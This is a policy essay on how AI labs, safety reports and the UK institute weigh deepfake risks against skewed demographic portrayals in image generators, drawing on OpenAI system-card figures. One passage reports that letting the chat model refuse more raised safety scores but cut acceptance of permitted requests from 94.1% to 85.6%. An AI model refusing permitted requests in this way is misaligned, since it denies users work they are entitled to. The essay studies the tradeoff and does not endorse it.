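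Saharia, Chan and colleagues gave the clearest warning in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), their paper on Google's Imagen model. They wrote that any generative model may drop some kinds of image, which could "further compound the social consequence of dataset bias". In small internal tests, Imagen tended to show people with lighter skin and in jobs that fit Western gender stereotypes. It also drew people less convincingly than other subjects. Raters preferred its pictures to real photographs for realism 39.5% of the time, and 43.9% when the researchers excluded captions that mentioned people.

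Saharia and colleagues cited these faults among their reasons for not releasing Imagen. They also cited the risks of harassment and misinformation, and the pornography and racist slurs that an audit had found in one of its data sources. They left a thorough study of its biases for later. Google went on to release newer versions, including Imagen 2, which generated the Gemini pictures that caused the 2024 scandal.

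Other warnings treat bias as part of the problem of deception. *Denoising Task Routing for Diffusion Models* (2023) mentions deepfakes and biased data together, but describes the resulting harm as "deceptive information" and the manipulation of public perception. This framing can easily miss gaps in who is represented, because a picture of a male engineer isn't deceptive.

NeurIPS now gives authors a checklist, which *Realism VS Accuracy* (2026) reprints. The checklist's main example of a harm worth mentioning is that better generative models could produce deepfakes for disinformation. It also lists fairness, but its example is technology that makes unfair decisions about specific groups. An author who followed these examples would think of deepfakes when improving an image generator and of loans or hiring when considering fairness, but neither example would prompt the author to count who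 appears in the pictures.

These papers are too few to show how common each warning is. The warnings also take little effort, because a researcher can write one without measuring anything.

### What OpenAI tests before a release

Companies have to decide which risks to spend money on measuring. The table compares four of OpenAI's system cards, each of which describes a model's risks and the tests it has passed or failed.

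| Model and date | Result for misuse | Result for who appears |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, October 2023 | None of the pictures made from 500 requests for public figures showed one, down from 2.5% in an early version | Score of 64.0 for varied prompts, when the best version tested scored 77.1 |
| GPT-4o images, March 2025 | 97.1% of attacks by outside testers produced no forbidden picture | 79% men and 67% white people in pictures of individuals |
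| ChatGPT Images 2.0, April 2026 | 99.1% of results safe on prompts designed to break the rules | None given |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5, September 2026 | 98.9% safe on such prompts for the main model | None given |

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reported that people in early users' pictures tended to be white, female and young. OpenAI responded by having ChatGPT add more varied descriptions of people to vague prompts. The score in the table measures how well ChatGPT did this, not who appeared in the finished pictures. The score without tuning was 60.8, so the released version achieved about a fifth of the improvement OpenAI had shown was possible. OpenAI chose this version to balance performance against speed and user experience, since the better versions needed a second language model to rewrite each prompt.

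Early rewriting also caused errors unrelated to history, such as adding a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a scene of tiny potato kings.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) is much more informative, because the company counted the people in the pictures. Its prompts, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", did not specify race or gender. In pictures of individuals, the share of white people fell from 90% with DALL·E 3 to 67% with the new model, and the share of Black people rose from 0% to 19%. But the share of East Asian people fell from 7% to 2%, and Southeast Asian people stayed at 0%. OpenAI concluded that the new model was less biased on every measure, which is true of its overall scores but not of every group.

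The same test found that 86% of the people DALL·E 3 depicted were men, although the 2023 card had described its pictures as mostly female. The earlier finding came from a prototype and the requests of early users, and the later one from a fixed set of prompts, so who appears "by default" depends heavily on what people ask for.

OpenAI also made 20 pictures from each prompt and checked whether they included more than one gender. Even with the new model, 54% of the prompts for individuals produced 20 people of the same gender. If every prompt had a 21% chance of producing a woman, less than 1% of them would do so. Many prompts therefore almost always produce men, and some almost always produce women, which the average doesn't show.

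OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it would use this measure to track progress. Neither the *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 nor the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) includes it or any other count of who appears in images. Both warn that greater realism could allow "more convincing deepfakes". OpenAI may still run demographic tests internally, and it has since published a card for Images 2.6. But users of Images 2.0 and 2.5 can't tell from those two cards whether the defaults improved.

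### How much the misuse figures show

The misuse percentages in the table are less precise than they look, and they don't form a trend because OpenAI changed its tests between cards. The April card, for example, implies that 0.9% of Images 2.0 results were unsafe and got past the safeguards, while the September card gives 1.64% for the same model on a different test.

The cards also don't give a failure rate for deepfakes. In September, OpenAI sorted its prompts into categories such as sexual content, politics and abuse, and put compromising pictures of real people under "other". A sexual picture of a woman could count as a failure in the sexual category whether she was real or invented.

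The percentages imply that this category had only 193 prompts, of which one got past the safeguards of the main 2.5 model and four got past those of Images 2.0. Chance could explain the difference. With one failure in 193, the true failure rate could be anywhere from nearly zero to almost 3%. Even if each attempt had only a 0.5% chance of success, a user who made 100 separate attempts would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the company suspended the account first.

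Stricter safeguards also block harmless requests. In the 2025 test based on outside testers' attacks, letting the chat model refuse requests raised the share of safe results from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered the share of permitted requests that the system accepted from 94.1% to 85.6%.

OpenAI has relaxed one of its rules on deepfakes. It tried to stop DALL·E 3 from drawing any public figure, but since 2025 it has let users make pictures of adult public figures who haven't opted out, within limits on sexual, violent and other harmful content. It justified the change by citing education, history, satire and political speech. The zero in the 2023 results therefore measures compliance with a rule that OpenAI has since dropped.

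### Which risks count as severe

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for capabilities that could cause severe harm. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, but not deepfakes or skewed portrayals. In March 2025, OpenAI's new image model didn't trigger any extra tests under the framework, although OpenAI described ways people could use it to harm those depicted.

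The framework has affected how OpenAI handles biological risk from image models. An expert found that a few of the pictures Images 2.0 made could help a novice with dangerous biological tasks, so OpenAI added safeguards suited to a high-risk model. It handles deepfakes outside the framework, through ordinary usage rules and filters. Neither a model that drew only men as doctors nor one that sometimes produced a sexual deepfake would cross any threshold in the cards.

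Saharia and colleagues treated bias as a reason to hold back Imagen, but it was a research project with no customers waiting, and withholding a commercial product costs much more.

### The International AI Safety Reports

Governments commissioned a series of scientific reports after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. The first, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), called bias a "well-evidenced problem" that remained unsolved. It also described fake content that harms individuals as relatively well documented.

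The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gave bias its own section. It discussed Gemini's historical pictures and image generators that mostly draw adults aged 18 to 40 when the prompt gives no age. It found that methods for reducing bias were unreliable, and that it is hard to know when bias against small ethnic or religious groups has fallen far enough. It added that dual-use risks are similarly hard to measure.

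A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covered eight areas of risk, none of them bias. Deepfakes remained prominent under criminal uses of AI. According to a footnote, the scope was narrower than in 2025, when the report also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The new edition focused on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and left broader concerns to other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel.

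Attention to bias fell between the editions, but the writers did not conclude that the problem had shrunk. The new scope makes some sense because better models make fakes more convincing. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which listeners mistook AI copies of voices for the real speakers 80% of the time. There is no similar reason to expect bias to grow whenever image quality improves.

Frontier capabilities are a less convincing reason to include sexual deepfakes, however. Bengio and colleagues point out that many of the tools are free or cheap and need no technical skill. A fake nude can humiliate someone without fooling anyone, so an older model may be good enough. The distinction between emerging and established risks therefore doesn't clearly separate deepfakes from bias.

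### The renamed British institute

The UK government made a similar choice more openly. When it launched its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it said the institute aimed to explore "all the risks", including social harms, according to eWeek. In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025).

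In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) listed the risks the institute would study, including weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The new remit excludes bias but covers part of the deepfake problem, because people can use deepfakes for fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry.

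Officials played down the change. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said it had focused on security from the start, and Kyle insisted that its work "won't change". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. If Hogarth was right, the announcement mostly made an existing priority official. Even so, other researchers learned from it that they couldn't expect the institute to lead on bias.

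The institute also provides administrative staff for the International AI Safety Report, which dropped bias as a topic a year later. The report's writers had full control of its content and attributed the narrower scope to wide consultation.

### What opinion polls can and can't rank

How the public ranks the two risks is much less clear. Bengio and colleagues cite polling in which people overwhelmingly said that making sexual deepfakes is deeply harmful. The surveys by Sim and colleagues and by Richter and colleagues instead asked what mix of women and men a generator should show.

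These answers can't show which risk worries people more, because one question is about whether an act is harmful and the other is about how a product should work. Someone who wants pictures to match the workforce might think a skewed generator is a serious problem or a trivial one.

A useful survey would describe each risk concretely and ask the same people to rate both on the same scale. The word "bias" alone could make respondents think of job applications or political opinions instead of pictures. The order of the questions also matters, because a respondent who has just read about fake nudes of schoolgirls may rate almost anything else as minor.

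### Severity against reach

The best argument for ranking deepfakes first is that they can severely harm a particular person. A fake nude can drive someone out of public life, and a scammer can use a fake voice to empty a bank account. Companies and courts can also act on a single picture without first agreeing on a baseline.

Skewed portrayals matter for a different reason. They reach people who have done nothing unusual. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing* reports the company's figure of more than 3 billion images a week. Suppose 1% of these show one person whose gender the user didn't specify. If 21% of those people are women, as in OpenAI's 2025 test, about 8.7 million images a week would show a man where an even split would have shown a woman.

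By comparison, Grok produced about 1.4 million sexualised pictures of women a week during the surge of January 2026, based on a cautious estimate by the New York Times. On these figures, the skewed pictures would do more total harm only if each did at least a sixth as much harm as a sexualised one. It is hard to believe that a drawing on a worksheet does that much harm. If 10% of OpenAI's pictures were skewed instead of 1%, the threshold would fall to about a sixtieth, which is still high.

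The comparison is rough. The Grok estimate isn't a count of deepfakes, and an ordinary week would have far fewer sexualised pictures than the surge did. An even split is only one possible baseline. But the calculation shows that a large number of pictures isn't enough to establish which risk is greater. It also assumes that many tiny harms can outweigh a few terrible ones, which philosophers dispute.

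Reach matters more in the argument about remedies. A developer controls a model's defaults, so one change can affect every vague prompt without anyone catching a wrongdoer. People who make deepfakes adapt to each new safeguard, and they can move to open models that no company can recall. Deepfakes are not always easier to prevent than skewed portrayals, even though they are easier to condemn.

### Whether weak evidence is a reason to wait

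Critics can reply that nobody has shown lasting damage from skewed pictures. The experiments by Glickman and Sharot and by Sim and colleagues had mixed results, and neither team followed viewers for months. A company that has to choose has good reason to stop a known injury before trying to prevent an uncertain one.

This reply justifies addressing the uncertain harm later, but not ignoring it. The experiments were short, so they couldn't have detected an effect that builds up over years. Some harm also doesn't depend on lasting changes in viewers. For example, people told Ghosh and colleagues that they felt hurt when they couldn't find themselves in the pictures.

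Evidence on deepfakes has gaps too. Bengio and colleagues write that data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited, because most evidence comes from incident databases and many victims don't report what happened. Nobody treats this as a reason not to act against sexual deepfakes, since individual cases are clear enough. A fair comparison therefore weighs strong evidence about individual deepfake cases against weaker evidence about the combined effect of many ordinary pictures.

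### Whether attention to one risk displaces the other

The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) treats sexual deepfakes and stereotyped pictures as parts of one problem. It argues that lawmakers have acted on the most publicised harms but largely failed to recognise the broader pattern. The same criticism seems to apply to OpenAI's cards, the British institute and the International AI Safety Report.

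This evidence doesn't show that work on deepfakes caused the neglect of bias. OpenAI stopped publishing demographic figures some time after March 2025, but other things happened in that period, including the US order against "woke AI". National security was at least as big a reason as deepfakes for the British institute's new remit. To show that one risk displaced the other, researchers would need to track staff, budgets or published tests over time and find that work on deepfakes gained what work on bias lost.

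Cost is also a poor explanation for leaving out a demographic test. OpenAI generated 6,944 images to test one mode of Images 2.0 for misuse. The same number of portraits would be enough to estimate the share that show women to within about one percentage point.

The remedies for the two risks conflict more clearly. Bengio and colleagues describe removing sexual images from training data as an increasingly effective way to make non-consensual intimate imagery harder to produce. When OpenAI did this for DALL·E 2, it removed more pictures of women than of men. For DALL·E 3, it loosened its broad filters and aimed narrower ones at graphic sexual and hateful images, which it says reduced the bias against generating women. A team that studied only deepfakes might have kept the stricter filter without noticing this bias.

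The remedies for bias and deepfakes can also support each other. DALL·E 3 used the same prompt-rewriting step to remove the names of public figures and to vary descriptions of people. A company that already checks every prompt and picture for misuse has most of the tools it needs to check which groups of people appear in its pictures.

### The two risks side by side

| | Deepfakes | Skewed portrayals |
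|---|---|---|
| Severity | Can be devastating for the person shown or deceived | Usually slight for each picture, though some viewers feel real hurt; long-term effects are uncertain |
| Reach | Often one target per picture, though millions may see it | Anyone who uses the generator or sees its pictures |
| Intent | Usually a user who means harm or accepts it | None needed |
| Measurability | People can judge a single picture, but nobody knows the total | Counting large groups is easy, but small groups need thousands of pictures and every gap needs a baseline |
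| Available remedies | Refusals, removal and prosecution, all weaker against open models | Better data, settings and defaults, once somebody chooses a target |
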